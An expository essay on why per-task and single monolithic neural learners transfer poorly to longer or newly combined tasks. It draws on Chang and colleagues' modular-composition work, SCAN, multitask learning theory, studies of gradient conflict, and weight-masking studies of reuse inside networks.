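# Why single-model and per-task learners struggle to transfer to more complex tasks: the compositional-structure critique

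## What does the critique claim about transfer to harder tasks?

Machine learning fits a program to examples instead of having a programmer write the rules. Usually the goal is for the trained program to do well on new examples of the same kind. Transfer is a more ambitious goal, in which learning some tasks improves performance on others. The most valuable case is transfer to tasks harder than any in training, since nobody can supply examples of every hard problem in advance.

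Chang, Levine and colleagues argued in *Automatically Composing Representation Transformations as a Means for Generalization* (2018; published at ICLR 2019) that the two usual ways of training on many tasks, using a separate model for each task or a single model for all of them, both transfer poorly to harder tasks. On their account, neither approach uses the smaller problems that the tasks share, so neither has an easy way to get from its training problems to larger problems made of the same pieces.

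### Tasks, learners and training

A task is a mapping from inputs to correct outputs that a learner has to reproduce. *How to Reuse and Compose Knowledge for a Lifetime of Tasks* (Mendez and Eaton, 2022) gives the usual formal definition: a set of inputs X, a set of outputs Y, a true mapping f from X to Y, a distribution D that sets how often each input occurs, and a loss L that measures how far the learner's mapping is from f. In the task "compute a + b × c and take the remainder after dividing by 10", the inputs are all triples of digits and the output is one digit. For example, 3 + 4 × 7 gives 1. Replacing the plus with a minus gives a different task on the same inputs. A task distribution is a family of such tasks together with how often each one occurs. In arithmetic, the family might contain every pattern of plus, minus and times signs.

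The standard assumption is that training and test examples come from the same distribution. Mendez and Eaton illustrate it with a service robot that can recognise the plates in one kitchen. The assumption holds for other plates in that kitchen, but fails when the robot moves to another kitchen or has to find the cutlery. Every test of transfer to harder tasks deliberately breaks this assumption.

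The learner is nearly always a neural network, made of simulated neurons joined by links that each carry a number called a weight. A neuron's activity depends on the weighted sum of the activity feeding into it. The weights are the network's parameters, and modern networks have anywhere from millions to trillions of them, according to *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025). Gradient descent sets the weights by repeating a cycle. The network answers some training examples, the cost function measures the error, an algorithm called backpropagation computes which direction of change in each parameter would reduce that error, and each parameter moves a little in that direction. The error depends only on the answers, so a network that multiplies first and then adds has the same training error as one that reaches the same answers by a quite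 different route.

Reinforcement learning handles problems that have no correct output for each step, only a verdict on the final result. The learner tries something, receives a reward or a penalty, and training makes the choices behind high rewards more likely. Large language models are networks trained to predict the next word or word fragment in trillions of words of text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers first train them on text and then apply reinforcement learning, among other techniques, to tasks with checkable answers such as mathematics and code. Many of these models now write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. This bears on the critique because it can split a hard question into easier ones without any change to the network's design.

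Three-term expressions with three possible operators form nine tasks, one for each pattern of operators. A per-task learner is trained on only one task, so covering all nine takes nine separate networks. A single learner, often called monolithic, is one undivided network trained on all nine, with the operators given as part of the input. Chang and colleagues favour a learner made of modules and a controller. Each module carries out one operation, such as multiplying two digits, and can be reused in other tasks. The controller chooses which module to apply next.

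### Two meanings of "harder"

A task can be harder than the training tasks because it mixes familiar steps in an unfamiliar way, or because it has more steps. Chang and colleagues proposed a test for each.

Suppose training covers three-term expressions and includes all three operators, but never puts multiplication and subtraction in the same expression. A new-combination test could then include 9 − 4 × 2, which still takes only two operations. A longer-combination test could include 3 + 4 × 7 + 6 × 2 + 5, which combines operators that did occur together in training but takes five operations instead of two. Success on either test counts as compositional generalization. Experimenters sometimes change both the combination and the length at once. In one version of their multilingual arithmetic test, Chang and colleagues used problems twice as long as the longest in training, with pairings of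 question language and answer language that training had left out.

Recent results give good reason to distinguish failures on longer sequences from failures to combine known rules. *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues, 2026) reports on networks trained on many small artificial languages so that they could work out a new language from 14 examples. No training sequence was longer than eight symbols. When the correct answer was longer, the networks stopped after the eighth symbol with probability 0.98 or more, even when the experimenters had supplied the first eight correctly. One of the networks, a transformer (the design behind today's language models), also failed to combine rules at lengths well within the training range. It answered both parts of a two-rule chain correctly but got the whole chain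 wrong.

Extra length also doesn't always add a new kind of difficulty, since a longer sequence may just repeat one familiar action more often. The benchmark study *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?* (2026) reports that every model solved fewer than 40% of the problems at one setting of its puzzles, although only 10.8% of the problems required sequences longer than those in training. Length can therefore explain fewer than one in five failures at that setting.

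### Why memorising fails

An expression of k one-digit numbers has ten choices for each number and three for each of the k − 1 operators between them, so there are 10ᵏ × 3ᵏ⁻¹ possible expressions. Each additional term multiplies the count by thirty. Chang and colleagues list the totals for one of their datasets, which had 210 training examples at two terms and 700 at each length from three to ten terms.

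| Terms | Operator patterns | Possible expressions | Training examples | Share seen in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 300 | 210 | 70% |
| 3 | 9 | 9,000 | 700 | 7.8% |
| 5 | 81 | 8.1 million | 700 | 0.0086% |
| 10 | 19,683 | 1.97 × 10¹⁴ | 700 | about 3.6 in a trillion |
| 20 | about 1.16 billion | 1.16 × 10²⁹ | none | none |

At ten terms, a data centre could still store every answer, since 2 × 10¹⁴ answers at one byte each would take up about 200 terabytes. But somebody would first have to supply all those answers as training examples, and they would not help with eleven terms. At twenty terms, the answers would not fit in all the storage on Earth.

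The number of distinct subproblems, by contrast, does not grow with the length of the expression. A subproblem is a smaller problem whose solution is a step in solving a larger one. Modulo 10, every step in these expressions applies one of three operators to two digits, so there are 3 × 100 = 300 possible steps, the same 300 that make up the first row of the table. Those 300 results are enough to evaluate an expression of any length, given the rule that multiplication goes first and the rest runs from left to right.

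The counting argument shows that a learner that does well on long expressions cannot be looking up whole answers, but it doesn't show what the learner does instead. A network might have learned the 300 facts and the ordering rule, or a looser regularity that holds for most expressions similar to those in training but fails on less similar ones.

### The four premises

The critique comes down to four premises:

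1. Harder tasks consist of subproblems that easier tasks also contain.
2. Per-task learners do not share their solutions to those subproblems.
3. A single learner shares its parameters across tasks, but it need not isolate the solutions to the subproblems inside them.
4. A learner organised around the subproblems would get further on harder tasks.

Chang and colleagues call the claim that harder tasks consist of easier ones the key assumption of compositional generalization. It is an assumption about the world, not the learner. They define a composite task as one that a learner can solve by solving one subproblem and feeding the result into another, as when 3 + 4 × 7 becomes 3 + 8 in arithmetic modulo 10. The critique does not apply to a family of tasks that has no such shared steps. Even when tasks do share steps, a learner doesn't have to use them. For example, Chang and colleagues note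 that a learner can translate English into Spanish by way of French, or directly.

Per-task learners share nothing almost by definition, since each has its own parameters and sees only its own data. Training one learner for every operator pattern at ten terms would take 19,683 networks, each of which has to learn multiplication separately. Mendez and Eaton argue more generally that a small set of reusable components can serve a combinatorially growing number of tasks, so a fixed number of tasks needs only logarithmically many components.

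Most of the disagreement concerns the single learner. Because it uses one set of parameters for every task, it could in principle hold one multiplication routine and use it everywhere. Chang and colleagues doubt that it will, and add that an undivided network is prone to interference, where training on one task worsens performance on another. The first three premises together establish only that a single learner need not isolate such a routine, so transfer is not guaranteed. Showing that it will struggle requires experiments.

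The critique claims that learners organised around the subproblems transfer to harder tasks better than undivided learners do, under one condition. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026), a restatement of the critique, says that a modular network can avoid the usual growth in the number of examples it needs only when its division into modules matches the division in the tasks. Chang and colleagues supported their comparison by building a modular learner and testing it against undivided ones on arithmetic and on distorted images of digits.

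### Where the worry comes from

The argument is older than modern neural networks. In 1988 Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, attacked connectionism, the programme of explaining the mind as a neural network. They observed that human abilities come in related groups. Someone who learns a language from a phrase book may know one sentence but not a closely related one, whereas a native speaker who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property systematicity and explained it by saying that thoughts, like sentences, have parts, and that both thoughts about John and the girl use the same parts. They also made an early version of the argument against memorising, writing that a theory of an unbounded ability may not rest on "inappropriate tricks" such as storing every input with its output.

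Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, point out that the dispute over systematicity was about explanation, not about whether networks would fail behavioural tests. They imagine a language with exactly four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A list of the four reproduces the language perfectly but doesn't explain why every speaker has all four and not, say, three. A system that builds sentences out of a, b and R does explain this.

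*How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026), however, recounts a reply by the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa, who concluded that representations with reusable parts do not by themselves entail systematic behaviour. Goodale and Mascarenhas concede a version of this, since one can write a symbolic grammar in which only a may come first, and that grammar will produce aRb and never bRa. They answer that such a grammar takes extra rules, so symbolic systems are systematic by default. Similarly, having a multiplication module does not guarantee that a modular learner's controller will use it in every setting where it would help.

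Experiments on modern networks began in earnest with Lake and Baroni's *Generalization without Systematicity* (2017). Their benchmark, SCAN, has 20,910 commands in simplified English, which the learner must translate into sequences of actions, so that "jump thrice" becomes JUMP JUMP JUMP. They trained recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time. When they trained on a random 80% of the commands and tested on the rest, the best network got 99.8% right, and training on only 4% was enough to get about 93% right. A lookup table could not have done this, because none of the test commands appeared in training.

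The best network scored 20.8% on commands needing 24 to 48 actions after training on commands needing at most 22. Telling it the correct length of the action sequence raised this to 60.2%, so stopping too early was only part of the problem. To test new combinations, Lake and Baroni trained the networks on "jump" alone and on every other verb in all its combinations, then gave them commands such as "jump twice". The best score was 1.2%. The same experiment with "turn left" gave 90.3%, apparently because the networks had seen the turning action in many other commands. Lake and Baroni concluded that the networks could not extract rules from their training data. A year later, the same group criticised this design and had networks rearrange only familiar words. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), they found considerably more evidence of systematic generalization but still judged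 that the networks had not learned compositionally.

Griffiths, who co-wrote the critique, and Lake, who co-wrote the SCAN paper, have since softened their positions. They were among five researchers who argued in 2025 that modern networks show compositionality comparable to that of humans on the same tests, with a gap that is "smaller than ever before". Goodale and Mascarenhas, and Willkomm and colleagues, dispute one of the main pieces of evidence, Lake and Baroni's 2023 network, and hold that the 1988 challenge remains open.

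### What "fundamental" could mean

People who call a limit on transfer fundamental may be referring to any of four things: what a network can represent, what training finds, what carries over to new data, or the resources needed to get there. Evidence for one is often not evidence for another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, treats the first three as separate questions.

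The strongest claim is that a network of the given kind cannot get the harder tasks right, whatever values its parameters take. This is false for arithmetic of bounded length, since an engineer could wire up a network by hand that applies the 300 digit facts in the right order. Fodor and Pylyshyn granted that networks can implement symbol-manipulating machines, but objected that a network's memory can't be expanded without adding units, which makes it a different machine. A network of fixed size may therefore fail on problems beyond a certain length without having any trouble with new combinations.

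Transfer may also fail because the training data cannot determine the answer. In an example from Griffiths and colleagues, two learners are told that "1, 2 → 3" is valid. One guesses that "3, 4 → 5" is also valid, while the other guesses "3, 4 → 3", and the example fits both guesses. Similarly, if every multiplication in training has 1 as a factor, the examples do not determine the value of 4 × 7. The learner needs either training tasks that sample the subproblems and their pairings more fully or a built-in assumption about the form of the rule; a bigger network will not help. Two theoretical studies formalize this. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) defines compositional generalization as being right on a strictly larger set of cases than training covered, and ties it to whether training can recover the hidden modules that produced the data. *Compositional Generalization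 from First Principles* (2023) gives conditions on the training data that are sufficient for this kind of generalization, and reports experiments in which generalization failed when the data violated them.

Training may also fail to find the solution even when a good network exists and the examples point to it. Gradient descent stops at parameters that fit the training set in some other way. This seems to have happened to Lake and Baroni's networks. They scored at least 95% on their training commands, which included "twice" with every verb except "jump". A sceptic can reply that nothing in the data showed that "jump" was the same sort of word as "walk", so the problem was the data after all. One way to make progress is to train a different learner on the same examples. If it succeeds, the examples contained enough information for a learner with the right starting assumptions.

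Finally, transfer may be possible but require too many examples. When Lake and Baroni added a few composed "jump" commands to the training set, accuracy on the remaining ones rose to 38.3% with eight of them, 77.8% with sixteen and 88.4% with thirty-two. So the network could largely learn to use the new verb in composed commands, but it needed dozens of examples for that one verb. Whether this is a real barrier depends on how the number of examples grows. If it grows with the number of possible expressions, it increases thirtyfold with every added term and exceeds any practical budget within a few terms, whereas if it grows with the number of subproblems, the learner only needs enough examples to learn 300 facts and an ordering rule.

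## Why would one learner per task, or one for all, fail to reuse subproblems?

Chang and colleagues place the two usual designs at opposite ends of one scale. At one end, a learner has a separate module for every problem, so nothing it learned earlier helps with the next one. At the other end, it has a single module for everything, and learning something new risks interference, also called negative transfer. Testing the first criticism requires measuring how much separate learners lose by sharing nothing, while testing the second requires checking whether a single learner's solutions transfer from one task to another.

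### What separate learners cost

Each of the nine three-term arithmetic tasks requires a table of 100 results for every different operator in its pattern. Three of the patterns repeat a single operator and need one table each, while the other six mix two operators and need two. Nine separate learners therefore have to learn 1,500 results in total, while a learner that shared its tables would need 300. At ten terms, nearly all of the 19,683 patterns contain all three operators, and separate learners would need about 5.75 million results in total, while the learner that shared its tables would still need 300.

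Theorists usually study a simpler kind of sharing, in which all tasks have a common first stage called the representation. It turns the raw input into a short list of numbers, and each task adds its own small predictor that works from the list. Suppose that a hospital has 1,000 measurements on each patient, that each task is to predict one disease, and that every disease depends on the same five weighted sums of the measurements but weights the five differently. A separate learner for each disease has to estimate 1,000 weights, while a joint learner estimates 5,000 weights once for the five sums and then only five more for each disease.

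| Diseases | Weights, separate learners | Weights, shared first stage | Shared total per disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 5,005 | 5,005 |
| 6 | 6,000 | 5,030 | 838 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 5,500 | 55 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 10 |

The number of examples a learner needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights it estimates. With one disease, learning the five sums doesn't help. With six or more, the shared first stage needs less data, and with 100 it cuts the data needed for each disease by a factor of about eighteen.

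Baxter proved a general result of this form in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2011, first published in 2000). With T tasks, a number of examples of order a + b/T is enough for each task, where a is the number a learner would need if it already had the right representation, and b measures how large a set of possible representations it has to search. In the hospital example, a is about 5 and b is about 5,000. Baxter also proved a lower bound of the same form for networks with yes-or-no features.

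Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes (2015), in *The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning*, split the cost differently. For T tasks with n examples each, the error in excess of the best achievable is typically at most about

A/√(nT) + B/√n,

plus a small allowance for unlucky samples, where A and B don't depend on n or T. The first part is the price of finding the representation, and all nT examples help to pay it. The second is the price of fitting each task's own predictor, for which only that task's n examples count. When the learner meets a new task, the first part shrinks only as 1/√T, so extra examples of the old tasks don't reduce it. In the extreme case, where each task consists of a single example that never varies, drawing that example again adds no information.

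Maurer and colleagues also proved that separate learning does badly in one case. The inputs are points on a sphere in d dimensions, each task sorts them by which side of a plane they fall on, and the directions of all the planes lie in one unknown K-dimensional subspace. With d = 1,000 and n = 100, a separate learner's error is at least 28% with 95% probability, compared with 50% for guessing. This bound covers every method whose results don't depend on the choice of coordinates. The guarantee for joint learning has much stricter requirements than the weight count in the table. It needs n to be far above K and far below d, and the number of tasks should be well above K²d, which is 25,000 when K is 5 and d is 1,000. If the data have only about K dimensions, Maurer and colleagues judge that sharing isn't worth the extra computation.

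These results support the complaint that separate learners waste data. They don't address the critique's main claim, because they assume that new tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks. If that distribution stops at five terms, a ten-term expression has probability zero, so the bounds guarantee neither success nor failure on it. The same is true of a pairing of operators that an experimenter deliberately leaves out. If a pairing is missing only by chance, the bounds cover it, but only as part of an average over tasks.

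The theory also has every task share the same first stage, so it has no place for a solution that serves as the first step of one task and the fourth step of another. In their survey, Mendez and Eaton make the same criticism of multitask and lifelong methods generally, because the designer decides in advance what the tasks will share, and it is usually an abstract representation that the learner cannot recombine.

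More tasks don't always help, even when the same classifier is best for all of them. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning*, studied this case with N datasets of n examples each. A learner that knew how each dataset related to the target task could combine them so that the error fell as N grew. Hanneke and Kpotufe proved that when the labels are noisy, no method that has only the examples can guarantee this, because it can't tell which datasets are informative about the target. A dataset may be so different from the target task that 10,000 of its examples are only as useful as 100 from the target, and the best combination may leave some datasets out entirely. Given a ranking of the datasets by closeness to the target, a simple procedure comes near the best possible result.

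At low noise, though, pooling all the data is nearly optimal. Arithmetic has no noise, so this limit gives little reason to expect trouble from pooled training there. The analysis doesn't cover tasks that share hidden parts but not a whole classifier.

Developers now rarely train separate models from scratch. They usually pretrain one network on a broad body of data and then fine-tune a copy for each task, continuing to train it for a while on that task's examples. This is close to the new-task setting of Maurer and colleagues, in which the learner keeps the representation and fits only a new predictor. The second premise as stated is false for such copies, since they all inherit what pretraining taught, but it still holds for whatever a copy learns during fine-tuning. If one copy becomes good at multiplying fractions and another at converting units, neither can solve a problem that needs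 both skills unless pretraining had already supplied the missing one. The pretrained network is itself a single learner trained on many things at once, so the argument against fine-tuned copies depends mostly on the third premise.

### How one task can undo another

Gradient descent moves the parameters against the gradient, which lists how fast a task's loss rises with each parameter. In *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) call two tasks' gradients conflicting when they point more than 90 degrees apart, which means their dot product (the sum of their entry-by-entry products) is negative.

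Take a network with two parameters and two tasks, A and B. A's gradient is (4, 1) and B's is (−1, 1). The total is 4 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = −3, so they conflict. Joint training follows the sum of the gradients, (3, 2). With a step size of 0.1, the first parameter falls by 0.3 and the second by 0.2. To a first approximation, the losses change as follows:

- A: 4 × (−0.3) + 1 × (−0.2) = −1.4
- B: (−1) × (−0.3) + 1 × (−0.2) = +0.1

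Task B gets worse, although it would have improved by 0.2 if the network had trained on it alone.

The total loss still fell by 1.3, so Yu and colleagues hold that conflict alone does no harm. They expect harm when two other conditions also hold. One gradient must be much longer than the other, so that it dominates the sum, and here A's is about three times as long as B's. The loss must also curve sharply, which makes the straight-line estimates above too optimistic, so that A gains less than 1.4 and B loses more than 0.1.

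Their remedy, PCGrad, removes the part of each gradient that conflicts with the other. In the example, A's gradient becomes (2.5, 2.5) and B's becomes about (−0.29, 1.18). With the same learning rate, a step along the sum of the new gradients lowers A's loss by about 1.25 and B's by about 0.15. In multi-task reinforcement learning, they reported success rates more than 30 percentage points higher than with earlier approaches.

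Later measurements in larger networks differ on how common conflict is. *MTV* (2026) trained one vision network on four objectives at once. The average cosine between pairs of gradients, which is 1 for the same direction and −1 for opposite directions, was between 0.14 and 0.27, and gradients conflicted in 16% to 24% of training batches. Training on all four objectives from the start worked better than adding them one at a time. *Mitigating Task Objective Conflicts for Continual Learning in Unified Multimodal Models* (2025), however, found negative cosines between the two tasks in a model that learned both to interpret images and to generate them. The damage predicted from the gradients had a correlation of 0.84 with the observed changes in loss.

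Negative transfer can also happen when gradients don't conflict. *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025) reports gradients for hardness and electrical resistivity that were almost exactly perpendicular, with an average cosine of −0.0002. Hardness predictions still got worse when the resistivity data greatly outnumbered the hardness data. The network explained 87% of the variation in hardness with about six resistivity examples per hardness example, but only 76% with 31 per hardness example.

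Gradient comparisons can also mislead when tasks share no training examples, because a difference between gradients may then reflect only a difference between datasets. *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) found, over 105 tasks in chemistry and drug safety, that similar gradients predicted a benefit from joint training with a correlation of 0.71, but only when the tasks shared training examples.

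### An undivided learner that failed

Mendez and Eaton (2020), in *Lifelong Learning of Compositional Structures*, built a sequence of 40 image tasks. Ten required distinguishing two handwritten digits, ten required distinguishing two kinds of clothing, and twenty required identifying a bird's species from ten candidates. The learner received no information about which of the three collections a task came from.

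The undivided baseline used one network for all tasks, except for task-specific input and output layers. The modular learners mixed a set of shared layers, with each task using its own weights for the mixture at each depth. For most of the modular learners, Mendez and Eaton first froze the shared layers while finding a good mixture for the new task, then adjusted the layers. All the learners in the comparison kept a few examples of earlier tasks to rehearse.

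| Learner | All 40 tasks | Digits | Clothing | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular, two stages, can add modules | 86.5% | 99.5% | 98.0% | 74.2% |
| Modular, two stages, fixed set of modules | 82.1% | 99.5% | 97.8% | 65.5% |
| Modular, layers and mixtures trained together | 72.8% | 98.9% | 97.0% | 47.6% |
| Undivided | 47.4% | 91.8% | 83.5% | 7.1% |

Guessing would get 10% on the bird tasks, so the undivided learner had learned nothing usable there. The learner in the third row had modules and still lost about half of the answers on the bird tasks, so modules weren't enough without a suitable way of training them.

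However, the tasks in this experiment arrived one after another, so a learner could fail either because the tasks were hard to combine or because it forgot the early ones while learning the later ones. Other runs in the same paper point to forgetting. In a version with more flexible mixing, on four other sets of tasks, the undivided learners did about as well as the modular ones right after learning each task but fell behind later.

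The undivided learner also did well when the tasks were alike. On 29 tasks of finding land mines in radar images, a single linear model was 93.5% accurate and the modular version was 93.6% accurate. The single model had a smaller error in predicting exam scores in 139 London schools, 10.34 against 10.65. Mendez and Eaton concluded that those tasks were so closely related that one model could capture them all. The study tested only new examples of the training tasks, so the failure on birds is evidence of interference or forgetting, and transfer to harder tasks remains untested.

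### Does removing the conflict help?

Two groups found in 2022 that methods for removing conflicts between gradients mostly don't beat training that simply adds up the losses. This suggests that conflicting gradients aren't the main obstacle to joint training.

Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, compared simply summing the task losses with PCGrad and several other specialised optimisers. They tested the methods on pairs of overlapping digits, 40 facial attributes, street scenes, and sets of 10 and 50 robot manipulation tasks. They trained the summed loss with standard single-task regularisation, and stabilised its training in the robot experiments. No specialised optimiser consistently beat it. PCGrad was about 35 times slower on the faces, and one PCGrad run on the 50 robot tasks took more than a week, compared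 with about 15 hours for the summed loss. They attribute part of PCGrad's earlier advantage on robot tasks to a weak baseline that had not normalised rewards across tasks.

Without measures against overfitting, plain joint training quickly brought the training loss on the face tasks close to its lowest possible value, so interference between tasks wasn't preventing the network from learning them. The network had trouble with new examples, and Kurin and colleagues argue that when the special optimisers help, they do so by reducing overfitting.

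Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, asked whether special optimisers find better compromises between tasks than plain weighting of their losses does. If two tasks share one parameter θ and have losses (θ − 1)² and (θ + 1)², no value of θ minimises both. Equal weights give θ = 0 and a loss of 1 on each task. Giving the first task three quarters of the weight moves θ to 0.5, and the losses become 0.25 and 2.25. Varying the weights traces out the Pareto front, the curve of compromises where neither task can improve without the other getting worse. A special optimiser is worth using only if it finds better compromises than weighting can.

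In translation from English into French and Chinese, every special optimiser landed on the same trade-off curve as plain weighting. These optimisers adjust the tasks' weights during training, but in most runs the weights barely changed. With French and Romanian, where French had 67 times as much data, one mixture of the two languages was best for both on new text, and only plain weighting found it. Xin and colleagues also showed that limited tuning can easily produce a false improvement. Trying only three widely spaced learning rates, a common way to save compute, made results vary six to seven times as much as rerunning the same settings from a different random start.

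Making the network deeper did improve the whole curve. Going from 120 million to 187 million parameters added about as much time per step as computing a separate gradient for each task. The small example shows why size can help. A network with one parameter for each task brings both losses to zero, but it does so by keeping the tasks separate, so it reuses nothing between them.

The argument about optimisers has continued. *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* (2025) found that methods for resolving gradient conflict matched or beat plain training in every setting it tried, and that much of the conflict was in the critic, the network that estimates future reward. But *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* (2026) notes that such methods can harm performance when tasks conflict only weakly. On images containing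 two digits or items of clothing, its own joint training method did better than training on each task alone. Conflict probably matters more in some kinds of reinforcement learning than in image recognition, where the evidence for using the plain sum of task losses is strong.

Studies with larger sets of tasks have found conflicting effects of adding tasks. In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling*, McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) enlarged a simple undivided network until it had as many parameters as the specialised designs that had been beating it, and it then outperformed them. Most of the gain came from enlarging the critic. Training on more tasks also helped the network keep its ability to learn, which tends to decay over long training. *Scaling Tasks, Not Samples* (2026) reports that a single learner controlling a simulated humanoid did better with four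 tasks than with one, and better still with nine, given the same total amount of practice.

*Mastering Massive Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Mixture-of-Expert Decision Transformer* (2025) found the reverse. The scores of its undivided baseline, a transformer that chooses actions, fell as tasks were added, steeply up to about 40 tasks and gently beyond 80. Between 20 and 80 tasks, the scores depended heavily on which tasks the experimenters picked. The choice of tasks may explain much of the disagreement, since nine humanoid movements have more in common than a broad sample of robot tasks. The 2025 robotics benchmark only partly fits this explanation. Plain training beat the specialised designs on 10 tasks and lost to the best of them by about 16% in success rate on 50, but the specialised designs showed no such gain on a set of obstacle-course tasks. Given McLean and colleagues' result,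 it is also unclear how much of the 16% came from extra parameters.

Language models have a version of the same problem. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) analyses reinforcement learning in which a model makes several attempts at each question. For each task, a number measures how much the attempts at a question vary, and interference between two tasks cannot exceed the product of their numbers. More varied attempts help a model discover good solutions to a single task, but they also allow more interference. Joint performance accordingly rose and then fell as the experimenters increased the variety.

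This evidence suggests that developers can often manage interference with tuning, larger networks and a sensible choice of tasks. But the scores are again for tasks used in training, and a network can do well on all of those without reusing anything.

### Separate copies inside one network

Suppose 4 × 7 appears in the training expressions only at the start. A network with one multiplication table gets it right in both places, start and end. A network with separate tables for products at the start and at the end also gets every training example right, but it fails when 4 × 7 appears at the end. Both networks have the same training loss, so minimising that loss does not favour the first network.

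Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, devised a way to find out which kind of network results from training. They train a network, freeze its weights, and choose one part of its job, such as addition. Then they train a mask, which marks each weight as kept or removed. Training rewards correct answers on the chosen part and penalises every weight the mask keeps, so the surviving weights are roughly the ones the part needs. Because gradient descent can't adjust a yes-or-no choice directly, the mask starts as a probability for each weight, initially 0.9, and these become firm choices at the end. Inverting the mask removes the weights the part needed and keeps the rest of the network.

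One study used masks to test whether a network uses different weights for different operations (specialisation) and the same weights wherever the same operation occurs (reuse).

To test for specialisation, Csordás and colleagues trained small networks to add or multiply two-digit numbers modulo 100, with a signal in the input to select the operation. The masks for addition and multiplication overlapped a good deal in the first and last layers and less in between. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition. A feedforward network, which passes its input through the layers once, tended to add when only the addition weights remained, even when the signal selected multiplication. So there was some specialisation, though the researchers doubted it was enough to prevent interference.

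For reuse, the network received four numbers a, b, c and d, and had to output a + b and c + d. Both sums are the same operation on the same range of numbers, but each had its own input and output neurons. For the feedforward network, the accuracies were:

| Weights left in the network | a + b | c + d |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% |
| Only those needed for a + b | 100% | 1% |
| All except those needed for a + b | 20% | 94% |

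The second row is weak evidence, because removing the input connections for c and d would be enough to ruin their sum. The third row shows that the network had learned addition twice, because c + d survived almost intact. If both sums had gone through a single adder in the middle of the network, removing it would have ruined both. A recurrent network gave a clearer result, 2% and 100%. It kept two adders even when it received one pair of numbers at a time and so could have used one adder twice.

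The duplication came from how the networks were trained, not from a limit on what they could represent. In another experiment, a network learned a series of digit-recognition tasks that differed only in how the pixels were shuffled. The efficient solution is to learn a new first layer that undoes the shuffling and reuse all the later layers. The experimenters made this easy by resetting the first layer for each task, yet the network shared few weights until it had almost no unused ones left. When they initialized each new mask to strongly favor weights already in use, the later layers shared heavily. But a designer can set this preference only by knowing in advance which weights should be reused.

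Csordás and colleagues also returned to SCAN, on which networks trained on "jump" only by itself had failed at "jump twice". To rule out missing evidence as the cause, they first trained the networks on all kinds of commands, including composed ones with "jump". They then trained a mask to keep the weights needed for a restricted set of commands, which contained "jump" alone and the other verbs in every combination. If the network computed "jump twice" from one set of weights for "jump" and another for "twice", the mask would keep both sets and "jump twice" would still work. Instead, accuracy on the composed "jump" commands dropped sharply. In the recurrent network, the mask had removed almost half of the output weights that produce the JUMP action, and these weights seem to have served particular combinations.

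The same thing happened with school-style mathematics, the case closest to the critique's concern with harder tasks. Networks learned tasks such as solving equations, differentiating and sorting, on problems of every difficulty. Applying masks trained only on the easy problems reduced the networks' accuracy on the hard ones, although the same rules govern both.

Masks are imperfect evidence, though, because the penalty on kept weights removes whatever the chosen examples don't strictly need. If a network contains both a general method and a shortcut that uses fewer weights and covers the easy cases, the mask may keep the shortcut and discard the general method. This weakens the inference from SCAN and the mathematics problems more than the inference from the two sums, where the second adder still worked after the experimenters removed the first. All these networks were also small by current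 standards, and the experiments don't settle what happens with far larger networks and more varied training data.

Csordás and colleagues suggest that networks fail to reuse subproblems because they have difficulty moving data. To use one adder for both sums, a network must bring a and b, and then c and d, to the same place in the same format. It can move numbers only through its weights, which ordinarily change them. Learning a second adder can therefore be easier than learning to deliver new numbers to the first. In Chang and colleagues' system, the controller also chooses the part of the expression that each module works on, so the modules don't have to learn to move the data.

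## How can the structure that tasks share be written down?

Csordás and colleagues could find a second adder in their networks only because they had already decided to look for addition as one of the parts. Every claim about reuse, or that a test task is longer than the training tasks or combines their parts in a new way, depends on a similar decision about what the parts are and how they fit together. There are at least six formal ways to specify this. They differ in whether the parts follow one another, act together or call each other, and these differences determine which tests of transfer make sense.

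### Problems as paths between representations

Chang and colleagues define a problem as a pair of random variables, X_in and X_out. For example, X_in might be a random two-operator expression in numerals, and X_out its value. They write a composite problem as p_a = p_b ∘ p_c, where the output of p_c is the input to p_b.

Together, the problems form what Chang and colleagues call the compositional problem graph. Each node is a distribution over representations, such as "two-operator expressions in numerals" or "single digits in Spanish", and a problem is a pair of nodes, one for the question and one for the answer. To solve it, the learner needs either an edge, which is a single transformation from the first node to the second, or a path of several edges through nodes that represent partly finished work.

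The experimenter trains on some pairs of nodes and tests on others. In a new-combination test, no training problem paired the two nodes, but a path of familiar edges connects them. In a longer-combination test, the starting node is further from the answer than in any training problem.

Each edge rewrites a whole expression, so the edges are not quite the same as the 300 digit facts that arithmetic tasks share. The step from 3 + 4 × 7 to 3 + 8, for example, uses the fact 4 × 7 = 8 and leaves the "3 +" unchanged. The same fact therefore appears in a different edge for every length of expression, and a learner can reuse it only if it can apply a small operation inside a large expression, as Chang and colleagues' modular learner does.

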